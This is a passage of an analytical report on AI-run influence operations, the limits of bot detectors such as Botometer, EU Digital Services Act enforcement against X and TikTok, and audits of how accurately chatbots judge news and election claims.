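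A missing mark is strong evidence that a picture is fake only if most genuine pictures carry one. Suppose half of a set of pictures are fake, and that 5% of the genuine ones and 1% of the fakes are marked. An unmarked picture is then 51% likely to be fake, barely above the original 50%. If 95% of the genuine pictures were marked, an unmarked one would be 95% likely to be fake. Until marks are that common, a platform that treated unmarked pictures as suspect would penalize many genuine ones, including those taken by witnesses with old phones.

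### An experiment that changed the ranking

Platforms could also change what their ranking favours. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X during the 2024 American election campaign. The 1,256 people who completed the study, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that sent their "For You" feed to the researchers' server before displaying it. There an LLM flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Before the researchers altered the feeds, about 10.6% of the posts people saw were of this kind.

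After three days of normal feeds, the researchers altered them for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, they moved flagged posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which reduced that group's exposure to those posts by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, they added flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the final ratings, those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with roughly three years of change in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling. People who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and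 sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey, so the effect on mood probably didn't last.

The experiment comparing X's ranked and newest-first feeds showed that ranking can shift political opinions. Piccardi's experiment showed that one kind of post matters, and that a platform can demote it without giving up ranking. But neither experiment measured whether people believed fewer falsehoods.

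One objection is that platforms would never agree to this because they profit from engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and think any effect would be small, but their study had too few participants to reassure a company. People who saw fewer flagged posts reposted 0.46% of the posts they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. These gaps may be due to chance, but if they are real, the platform would lose more than a third of its reposts.

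This experiment supports changing the ranking, but it doesn't show that a platform can get the same benefit the way some people want, by judging only behaviour and staying neutral about what people say. The LLM judged content, and it demoted sincere partisans as readily as bots. One of its eight features was "biased evaluation of politicized facts", which is hard to recognise without some view of what the facts are.

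Bridging, which favours content approved by people who usually disagree, might be easier to defend because users supply the judgements. X uses it to select Community Notes. Ranking a whole feed this way is harder, since a rule that rewards agreement across party lines could bury an accurate story that one party dislikes.

### What European law requires

The EU has made some of this a legal duty. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its services. The same duty applies to other platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The risks include harm to elections and public debate, and platforms must consider how fake or automated accounts could make them worse. These platforms must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling.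 The experiment on X's feeds suggests that this option may do little for people who have spent years on the ranked feed and followed the accounts it recommended.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its main actions against X and TikTok so far are these:

| Platform | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| X | Paid checkmark, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | Fined €120 million in December 2025; X is challenging the fine in court |
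| X | Feed algorithm | Investigation opened in December 2023 and extended in January 2026 |
| X | Grok | Investigation opened in January 2026 |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings in February 2026 |
| TikTok | Protections on minors' accounts | Preliminary findings in July 2026 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the "For You" feed | Preliminary findings in November 2026 |

The fine on X was the first under the DSA. Part of it was for selling "verified" checkmarks to anyone without meaningfully checking who they were, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The extended investigation covers X's switch to a feed algorithm based on Grok, the marketing news site PPC Land reported.

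In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to give researchers free access to public data and improve its advertising archive. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, partly because of its audit arrangements. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan.

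The November case against TikTok comes closest to what critics of engagement ranking want. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called it the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The officials chose to examine videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, on themes such as sadness and body image, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch. If TikTok also did this for political videos, operators might gain less from manufactured engagement. TikTok can still contest the findings. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that it called the February findings "entirely meritless".

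None of the three sets of findings against TikTok concerns elections, although the Commission opened a case on that subject in December 2024, after the first round of Romania's presidential election. European enforcement has therefore given platforms more guidance on checkmarks and teenagers than on influence operations.

The law also relies on platforms to describe their own risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make and spread at least 23,000 such images on X. Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve with contested material if they can't enforce the law against content that almost nobody disputes is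 illegal.

Other critics fear too much enforcement. ADF International, a legal group supporting X's court challenge, calls the DSA an "online censorship law" in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026). That label describes the fine poorly, because the fine didn't require X to remove any posts. The objection is stronger against the duty to reduce risks to public debate, because a government could press a platform to treat an opposition movement's enthusiasm as suspicious coordination. Schroeder and colleagues accept that governments could use badly designed mandates as political weapons. They also note that politicians are often prolific sources of misleading claims, so some may prefer to leave the problem alone.

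Enforcement has also become a diplomatic dispute. In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The Commission replied that it had a solid case and would defend it.

### Using both remedies

A platform that removed every fake account would still have real users like Dana. In Vosoughi's Twitter data, false news spread further than the truth even with the bots removed. Rules about behaviour deliberately leave people like Dana alone, because they have a right to be wrong in public. An explanation is one of the few remedies that suits them, so the case for AI help is strongest for the problems that remain after a platform has dealt with fake accounts.

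A platform could also combine the two remedies before the facts are known. At noon an AI tool could report only that it had found no evidence either way. The platform could use that answer, together with signs of coordinated likes, to stop recommending the post to strangers until the waterworks published its results at five. Followers of the page would still have seen the post, but Omar might not have. But if the water really had contained lead, the same delay would have kept a true warning from people drinking it. A platform would need a quick way to reverse such decisions, and perhaps a rule against restricting safety warnings unless the evidence of fake accounts was very strong.

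Piccardi's browser extension combined both kinds of remedy, because it ran on the user's own computer and changed the ranking without X having to rewrite its algorithm. A similar extension could demote posts that a user's chosen tool flags as manipulative, which is close to the AI shield that Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to offer. But the experimental version added about three seconds when the feed first opened, worked only in a desktop browser and sent people's feeds to an outside server. People would also have to install the extension, and those who did would probably be the careful users again.

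## Whether fake accounts can be recognised when AI runs them

An AI shield in a reader's browser and a detector on a platform's servers both have to tell fake accounts from real ones. This was already hard when bots posted the same sentence repeatedly, and it is harder now that an LLM can give every account its own writing style. How much harder depends on whether a detector examines accounts one at a time or compares them with each other.

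### Scoring one account, or comparing many

The earliest detectors applied simple rules to individual accounts. According to *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, they flagged an account if it posted constantly, repeated itself or followed far more people than followed it. Operators could easily program bots to avoid these patterns, so researchers turned to software that learns from examples.

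Botometer, the successor to BotOrNot, was trained on tens of thousands of Twitter accounts that people had labelled "bot" or "human". It scores an account from 0 to 1 using about a thousand features, including the account's age, how often it posts, who its contacts are and which parts of speech it uses. A score near 1 means the account resembles the labelled bots, so the accuracy of the labels limits the accuracy of the score.

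The other approach looks for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. Suppose a real follower of Marlow Bay Today has a 1-in-20 chance of liking a given post within ten minutes. Her chance of doing so for six posts in a row is 1 in 64 million. If 80 accounts all do it, somebody is almost certainly coordinating them, even if each one looks human.

That calculation assumes that a person's six likes are independent of each other. Fans who get a phone alert for every post would break this assumption, and a detector might mistake them for a botnet. Comparing accounts also cannot catch a lone fake, such as the man in St Petersburg who posts as "Ashley from Ohio".

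### What people asked Botometer

Anyone could type an account's name into Botometer's website and get a score. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026), who works at the Indiana University centre that runs Botometer, used the server's records to find out which accounts people suspected of being bots, and when.

The records cover September 2020 to June 2023. Most of the 251 million queries came from researchers' programs, so Elmas removed anyone who sent more than 500 in a day or sent them faster than a person could read the results. That left about 1.2 million queries about 834,749 accounts.

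The accounts people checked mostly didn't fit the stereotype of a bot. The typical checked account was almost four years old and had 591 followers, while the typical active Twitter account was two years old and had 154. Names ending in a long string of digits, which many users think are a sign of a bot, were barely more common among the checked accounts (9.6%) than elsewhere (8.8%).

Botometer's users checked political, promotional and cryptocurrency accounts far out of proportion to their number. They checked few accounts of Korean pop fans, though these fans post a great deal and often repeat themselves. Users may have been reacting more to what an account promoted than to how automated it looked, or, being mostly English speakers, they may rarely have come across Korean pop.

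People also became suspicious of accounts that were in the news. On 5 August 2022, while Elon Musk was in a legal fight with Twitter over how many bots were on the platform, 217 people checked Musk's account. It scored 0.30, nearer the human end of the scale.

Only 16.5% of the checked accounts scored 0.8 or higher, compared with 28.3% of those that at least five people had checked on the same day. When Elmas looked again in August 2026, X had suspended 22.3% of the accounts checked by at least five people in a day and an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. This suggests that an account several people suspect is more likely to be a bad one, although X suspends accounts for many reasons and had not suspended most of these.

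The website stopped working in the summer of 2023, after Twitter restricted access to its data. A revived version gives only past scores. Any similar tool faces the same risk, because the platform can cut off the data at any time.

### The case against Botometer

Hundreds of studies used Botometer to count bots, and some critics think many of those counts are worthless. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts. Nearly half were easy cases: members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and bots whose profiles often identified them as bots. The rest came from a set that Botometer's makers had labelled by hand. The study collected scores daily for three months in 2019.

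A randomly chosen bot would have scored higher than a randomly chosen human 85% of the time. The figure was 93% when American politicians were compared with the mostly English-language bots, but 77% when German politicians were compared with the same bots, so the tool seems to have had trouble recognising German-speaking humans. Scores also changed enough over the three months to move some accounts from "human" to "bot" or back.

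Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then adjusted the mix so that 15% of the accounts were bots, to match an estimate for Twitter as a whole. On average across strict and lenient cut-off scores, only about half of the accounts that scored above the cut-off were bots.

*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that in April 2018 Botometer gave 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5, the most common cut-off for labelling an account a bot. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4%. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that Botometer's makers had added those politicians to the training data as examples of humans, which would fix the error only for Congress. In May 2019 the tool still misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of a German news agency as bots. It also misclassified 61% of the bots in one public collection as humans.

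Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated a study of people who followed German political parties on Twitter. The original study had used a strict cut-off of 0.76 and reported that 9.9% of the followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. With the same cut-off in 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8%. The bots' share is unlikely to have grown fivefold in 20 months, so the tool had presumably changed. They picked 109 of the supposed bots at regular intervals down the list and examined each one by hand. Across all their samples, they inspected several hundred accounts and found no social bots, which they defined as automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion.

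That definition is narrow, and they did find a few accounts that automated some of their posts. They also judged accounts by reading the posts and looking for odd timing, which is a bigger limitation now because an account run by a good LLM might pass that inspection.

Botometer's makers themselves warned in their first paper that its accuracy figures would overstate future performance because the training data were old. On their website, they advised against treating every account above a chosen score as a bot. They also added a more cautious figure that assumes 15% of accounts are bots, but Gallwitz and Kreil point out that the 15% came from an earlier version of Botometer.

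These replies are a better defence of the tool than of the studies that ignored the advice. The scores do seem somewhat informative, since in Elmas's data X's suspension rate ranged from 6.5% to 23.3% across score bands and mostly rose with the score. That relationship is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate, but much too weak to justify calling a particular person a bot.

The criticism affects both sides of the argument about 2016, because Shao's study of unreliable news and Vosoughi's study of false news both used this tool. Shao's team classed 6% of accounts as bots. A detector that wrongly flags 6% of humans would produce the same figure if there were no bots. But those accounts posted 31% of the tweets, so a small group of very active accounts spread much of the material, whether or not software ran them.

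### Why a good detector flags so many people

Even a detector much better than Botometer would wrongly flag many people if bots are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and that a detector catches 90% of bots and clears 95% of humans. It flags 45 bots and about 48 people, so more than half of the accounts it flags belong to people.

The same detector does better where bots are more common:

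| Bots among 1,000 accounts | Bots flagged | People flagged | Chance that a flagged account is a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 50 | 45 | about 48 | 49% |
| 150 | 135 | about 43 | 76% |

A researcher who counted every flagged account in the middle case as a bot would report that 9.25% of the accounts were bots, nearly twice the true share. Gallwitz and Kreil call this kind of estimate circular, because choosing a sensible cut-off requires knowing roughly how many bots there are, which is what the researcher wanted to find out.

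There is a way out if the researcher knows how often the detector errs:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (9.25 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 5%, which is right. But if the false-alarm rate for these users were 9.25% instead of 5%, the same flags would mean there were no bots. Botometer's false-alarm rate ranged from 0.4% to 47% for the same politicians, so nobody could safely assume a figure for a new group.

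A second test helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Running the 93 flagged accounts through a second detector with the same error rates would then leave about 41 bots and two or three people. Comparing accounts with each other might serve as the second test, but its errors would probably overlap with those of the first, since both could flag someone who reposts everything her party publishes.

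### From a ChatGPT botnet to AI agents

The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, a 2023 study by Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, describes a network usually known as fox8. More than a thousand fake Twitter accounts used ChatGPT to write posts promoting dubious cryptocurrency and news sites, illustrated them with stolen pictures, and replied to and reposted each other.

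The best AI-text detectors then available couldn't distinguish these accounts from human ones, but the accounts' coordination still revealed that they were fake. AI-written text is even weaker evidence that an account is fake today, because many honest people use an LLM to polish their posts.

The fox8 accounts used AI mainly to write text, but by 2026 some operators had also given AI agents control of their accounts. A New York Times investigation from September, summarised in the Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), reported that state-backed groups in China and Iran, and two private Israeli firms, had run thousands of fake accounts this way. Hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political information. American officials said this was one of the first times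 that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

One of the firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group. According to the investigation, IntelEye ran about 1,000 accounts before Israel's elections, posting both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The company says this was defensive research into how people could misuse AI models, and that it doesn't run influence campaigns. Posting for both sides is consistent with such research, but also with working for two clients or trying to start arguments.

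Agents don't seem to solve every problem. IntelEye's co-founder said that it had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments hadn't increased engagement much.

These groups used models that anyone can download, which removes a useful source of evidence. A company that runs its own model can see an operation while the operators are still preparing it. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes operators who wrote instructions in Simplified Chinese, asking for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI could see those instructions, while readers saw only the posts. When an operator runs DeepSeek on a private computer, nobody else sees the instructions.

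Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives two examples of what such access can reveal. An Istanbul technology company had used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, with about 1,000 fake X accounts. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target messages to each of the country's 222 constituencies. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one official, but those numbers came from the company's own software, and Anthropic found no sign that the campaign had reached real communities.

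The other example shows how a group can be detected even when its members look unrelated. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake local news sites, each with its own X account, and more than 250 accounts that commented on their stories. It used Claude to rewrite the articles in about 20 languages and for opposing political audiences. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. They also shared web infrastructure, which let investigators trace them to a single operator.

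X has revealed much less about how it recognised the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* describes posts by 200 of them, including AI-made cartoons and warnings that data centres would raise household electricity bills. DiResta points out that X hasn't explained what the other 199,800 did.

Without that information, outsiders can't tell how many of the accounts were really fake. On a platform with 500 million accounts, a detector that wrongly flagged one person in 2,500 would flag about 200,000 people. X may have much better evidence, because it can see login patterns and device information that nobody else can. Twitter used to give outside researchers the posts from networks it had removed, so they could at least check what the accounts had done.

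### How much of the AI swarm exists

To count as the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warn about, these campaigns would have to meet a demanding definition. Besides keeping lasting identities and adapting to reactions, the agents must remember what they have done, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, work with little human oversight and be able to operate across platforms.

The paper names five advances that would make such swarms more dangerous than older botnets. Its wording is mostly conditional. For example, a single operator "could" run thousands of personas, and swarms "may" improve themselves. The cases described by Anthropic, Meta and The Jerusalem Post provide evidence for parts of each advance.

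| Advance | Documented in 2026 | Still a projection |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating in real time | Agents that open and run networks of accounts | Thousands of agents that divide up work and develop their own norms |
| Finding and entering communities | Software that targets voters by constituency | Agents that map a social network and win followers in it unaided |
| Passing as human | Invented people with matching photos, videos and life stories | Behaviour varied enough to defeat comparison between accounts |
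| Improving through feedback | Dashboards on which operators follow likes and views | Agents that run millions of small tests and spread the winning versions |
| Staying active for years | Saved instructions that operators reuse across hundreds of sessions | Agents that slowly change a community's language and identity |

The third advance matters most for detection. Comparing accounts works because members of a network behave alike, but Schroeder and colleagues expect AI agents to vary their vocabulary and posting times enough to hide the similarity. They also expect operators to train swarms to imitate the patterns of real grassroots movements.

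But hiding makes an operator's fake accounts less effective. The fake likes in Marlow Bay helped because they came in a burst soon after the post appeared. If the firm had spread them over a week to look natural, the ranking would have been unlikely to favour the post on Monday. A hundred accounts that never support each other are hard to connect, but they also lose much of the advantage of acting together.

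This argument applies to amplification more than to persuasion. An agent that joins a parents' group, helps people with school forms for six months and then mentions the water doesn't need a burst of likes to persuade people. It would be hard to detect by comparing accounts, unless its operator had a hundred others doing much the same in other towns.

### The networks that detectors catch

The best evidence that detection still works comes from Meta. Every influence network in its August 2026 report used generative AI, but Meta says it still identified them through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts. One network used AI to create both the faces of people who didn't exist and videos of them talking.

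Good writing didn't help one network based in Ukraine and Bulgaria. It used LLMs to write unique articles and published them under the names of invented journalists, but a group of its accounts then posted identical messages in quick succession.

Meta describes the defenders' advantage as "likely not indefinite" and considers agents that plan and adapt by themselves a real change. It had seen no extensive use of such agents by August, but a month later the New York Times investigation described campaigns, some of them on Facebook and Instagram, in which agents did most of the work.

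Meta's report also can't show how many networks Meta missed, because it lists only those it found. If the most careful operators had all escaped, the report would look much the same, and Meta could still truthfully say that behaviour had exposed every network in it.

Comparing the lists of two independent investigators can show roughly how many networks both have missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Meta finds 40 networks on its services and an AI company finds 20, and that 10 are on both lists. Meta has then found half of the AI company's networks. If it has also found half of all networks, there are about 80, and neither company has found 30 of them. The real number would be higher if some networks are hard for both companies to see.

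In practice, comparisons do turn up missed accounts. Meta found the network with the fake think tank after OpenAI shared information. DiResta recalls that the Stanford Internet Observatory searched X for accounts that Meta had identified, and found 81 linked to China still active. Meta had shown that those accounts could be detected, so X had either missed them or left them up.

For now, a platform can probably still recognise many AI-run networks if it tries. This is much harder for a reader's own AI shield, because it can compare only public posts, and their text is what AI imitates best. The shield would work much better if the platform shared some of its private evidence, perhaps as a score for each account.

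### Calling people bots

Every detector makes some false accusations, and people also make them without one. Elmas cites research by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2024), who found that Twitter users increasingly called others bots to discredit and dehumanise them in political arguments. Schroeder and colleagues fear that such accusations will themselves become a weapon. As AI accounts become more convincing, accusing anyone of being a bot becomes more plausible.

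Elmas's records suggest that combative people are especially likely to be mistaken for bots. When at least five users checked the same account on one day and that account had mostly been replying to others, its typical bot score was only 0.48, lower than for accounts that mostly reposted, so the users may often have been checking a person who argued persistently.

Powerful people can also direct suspicion at their opponents. In October 2022 Musk asked his followers to vote on a peace plan for Ukraine. When the vote went against the plan, he blamed a "bot attack". Later that month many Botometer users checked the same group of Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts. One belonged to Mykhailo Podolyak, a Ukrainian presidential adviser who was not a bot and had publicly rejected the plan. The timing doesn't prove that Musk's remark caused the checks.

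People can dismiss a whole movement, as well as a person, by calling it fake. DiResta warns that politicians have inflated X's 200 accounts to 200,000 Chinese accounts that supposedly manufactured the opposition to data centres. Many Americans do worry about their electricity bills, and did before any Chinese operator took up the subject. DiResta thinks some on the American left made the same mistake about "Russian bots" after 2016.

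People wrongly accused of being bots have few ways to clear themselves. Botometer let its users dispute a score and explain why, and those who labelled an account human mostly wrote that it was theirs or that they knew the owner. Many were surely telling the truth, but the operator of a fake account could have written the same thing.

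## How accurately AI judges claims

A tool that checks claims can miss a false claim or label a true one false, just as a bot detector can miss a bot or flag a person. It should also abstain when the evidence is weak and cite sources that support its verdict. A tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### What a single score can hide

Suppose two tools check the same 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. The numbers are invented.

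| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught, out of 100 | 95 | 45 |
| True claims wrongly called false, out of 900 | 55 | 5 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 1,000 | 940 | 940 |
| Share of "false" verdicts that are wrong | 37% | 10% |
| Score on a test that uses only the false claims | 95% | 45% |

Both tools are right 94% of the time, but more than a third of the claims that Tool A labels false are true. Tool B rarely labels a true claim false, but it misses most of the false ones. Because 90% of the claims are true, a tool that labeled every claim true would be right 90% of the time.

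The last row matters because several of the best-known audits test chatbots only on false claims. On such a test, Tool A looks twice as good as Tool B, and a tool that called everything false would score perfectly. These audits measure how often chatbots catch false claims but provide very little evidence of how often they label true claims false.

Chatbots sometimes call true claims false. Full Fact asked several of them about content its staff were checking, and in August 2026 it listed 39 major errors from five months of testing. Gemini 3.1 Pro said real footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated. Grok said Zohran Mamdani was not mayor of New York. The list doesn't give an error rate.

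On X, Grok's mistakes about true posts are hard for other users to correct. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Community Notes contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming that some of these posts were accurate, but X's code never displays such notes.

### Answering more often

NewsGuard regularly tests the leading chatbots on false claims in the news. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the chatbots repeated the false claim 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero because they had gained live web search.

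The title is accurate, but the share of answers that corrected the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Whether the chatbots had become more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a right answer does good, the net benefit per 100 questions fell slightly, from 33 (51 − 18) to 30 (65 − 35). If it does three times as much harm, as in the earlier example of Dana's question, the net benefit fell from −3 to −40, and the chatbots should have kept declining to answer as often as before.

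These rates also depend heavily on which claims NewsGuard picks. The chatbots failed, by repeating a claim or not answering, 40% of the time in June 2025 and 25% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The chatbots are unlikely to have improved that much in a month. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, were tested on ten false claims and repeated them more than 28% of the time.

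An average also hides large differences between products. In the August 2025 test, Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time, Gemini 17%, ChatGPT 40% and Inflection's Pi 57%, according to The Decoder. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the ranking is out of date.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that its testers play three kinds of user: someone asking innocently, someone who already believes the claim, and someone who wants help writing propaganda. The third kind of request tests whether a chatbot will help a propagandist, not how well it checks facts, so an honest reader's risk is probably lower than the overall rate.

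### Foreign propaganda in July 2026

The test that NPR ran with NewsGuard in mid-July 2026 is closer to ordinary use. It covered 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. The testers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, two questions about each story. One was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

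On average, the chatbots debunked the story roughly three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. When Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, for example, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. The testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was wrong.

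Meta AI did worse on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The real source was a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

NPR also tested search engines, which people might have used instead of chatbots. The first page of search results left a false story entirely unchallenged more often than chatbots did, and the AI summaries above the results did so more often still. Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Microsoft said that its answers were grounded in search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The failed searches that NPR reported to Microsoft no longer produce a summary.

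Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. The first objection is fair, since all the questions were about state propaganda and a success rate of three-quarters on them doesn't measure how accurate chatbots are on other topics.

### Voting rules in June 2026

Questions about voting test whether a chatbot can get changeable facts right, rather than whether it can reject a lie. The earlier comparison of English and Spanish answers comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models, with web search on, 15 ordinary questions and five loaded ones for each of ten American states, in both languages.

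The table gives the share of ordinary questions that each model answered accurately and completely.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | below 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

In English, 12% of the answers were inaccurate or outdated, and another 16% left out something a voter might need. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. In at least one of the two languages, every model gave Pennsylvanians outdated advice that a missing or wrong date on the envelope could by itself invalidate a postal ballot, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

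The same models did far better on the loaded questions, which contained false or misleading claims. They refuted 91% of these claims in English and endorsed about 1%. De la Fuente and colleagues think this is because journalists and fact-checkers have written far more about past claims of election fraud than about a changed deadline in Arizona.

Models also left out facts that they could supply when asked directly, which is a problem for voters who don't know that a rule exists and so can't ask about it. Utah requires postal voters to write four identification digits on the ballot envelope, but officials can still accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. Ten of 12 answers to questions about the digits mentioned the signature check, but only four of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting did.

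These scores are rough. The researchers asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces instead of the public apps. They also chose states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, so the models may perform better across the whole country.

The measured accuracy of AI depends heavily on how strictly researchers mark the answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed once the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources.

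AI answers have probably become more accurate over the past few years. AP's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* (2024) reported that experts and election officials rated more than half of five models' election answers inaccurate in February 2024. States United's *AI and Elections*, done before the 2026 midterms, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI had become more accurate but still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers. The two tests differ too much to show how large the improvement was.

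### Whether the sources support the answer

NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine of the individual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabrications. States United cites a much worse result from a study The New York Times commissioned in early 2026, in which 37% to 56% of the answers were unsupported, depending on the model.

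These findings may be compatible, because one is a rate per claim and the other seems to be a rate per answer. If each claim has a one-in-nine chance of being unsupported, and an answer makes five claims, the chance that at least one is unsupported is 1 − (8/9)⁵, or about 45%. So sources can support most claims even if many answers contain at least one unsupported claim.

More links don't seem to mean better answers. In the voting study, GPT-5.5 cited the fewest sources (867, almost all government pages) and Gemini 3.5 Flash cited the most (2,648, of which 38% were government pages), yet these were the two most accurate models. But only a third of the answers with no links were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish, probably because the model hadn't searched.

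### Which claims are easy and which are hard

Claims about settled science should be the easiest for AI to judge. Thousands of independent sources agree that smoking causes lung cancer, so a model has probably learned the same answer in training as it finds when it searches. The audits by NPR and NewsGuard test few such claims because they draw on current news. The closest evidence comes from the voting study, where models did best on specific, much-discussed claims about past fraud.

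Breaking news is hard for AI to judge because false reports often appear before reliable ones. NewsGuard measured a high failure rate in June 2025, the month war broke out between Israel and Iran and two state lawmakers were shot in Minnesota. NewsGuard (2025) attributes the failures to a shortage of reliable information while false claims were already spreading widely.

Chatbots reply quickly even when this shortage is at its worst. In *Fact-check?*, Grok typically answered within 59 seconds. About 84% of the posts never received a Community Note of any kind, and when X displayed one, it typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Grok may therefore be answering questions about an hour-old story before anyone could have checked it.

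A chatbot's accuracy also depends on how the question is worded, and people who ask about a rumour often repeat its mistakes in the question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six commercial chatbots on emerging news, which found "acute fragility under imperfect prompts" and large differences between regions of the world.

Local claims are hard for AI to judge because few people write about them. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, October 2026) reports on a Washington Post test of six popular chatbots, with addresses in every American county. The chatbots failed 48% of the time to say which congressional district an address was in. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The companies' partnerships with suppliers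 of election information didn't prevent these errors.

Comparing models can help show whether errors come from the sources or the model. On the voting questions about Arizona, no model scored above 70%, and the best and worst were only 23 percentage points apart, which suggests that good, current information was hard for any of them to find. On the Ohio questions, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so the information was evidently available, and some models used it much better than others.

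Answers in languages other than English tend to be worse, but not always because they contain more falsehoods. In the voting study, incomplete answers accounted for about 64% of the drop in quality in Spanish. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), a NewsGuard audit in seven languages, found a more serious gap. The ten leading chatbots gave a false answer or none more than half the time in Russian and Chinese.

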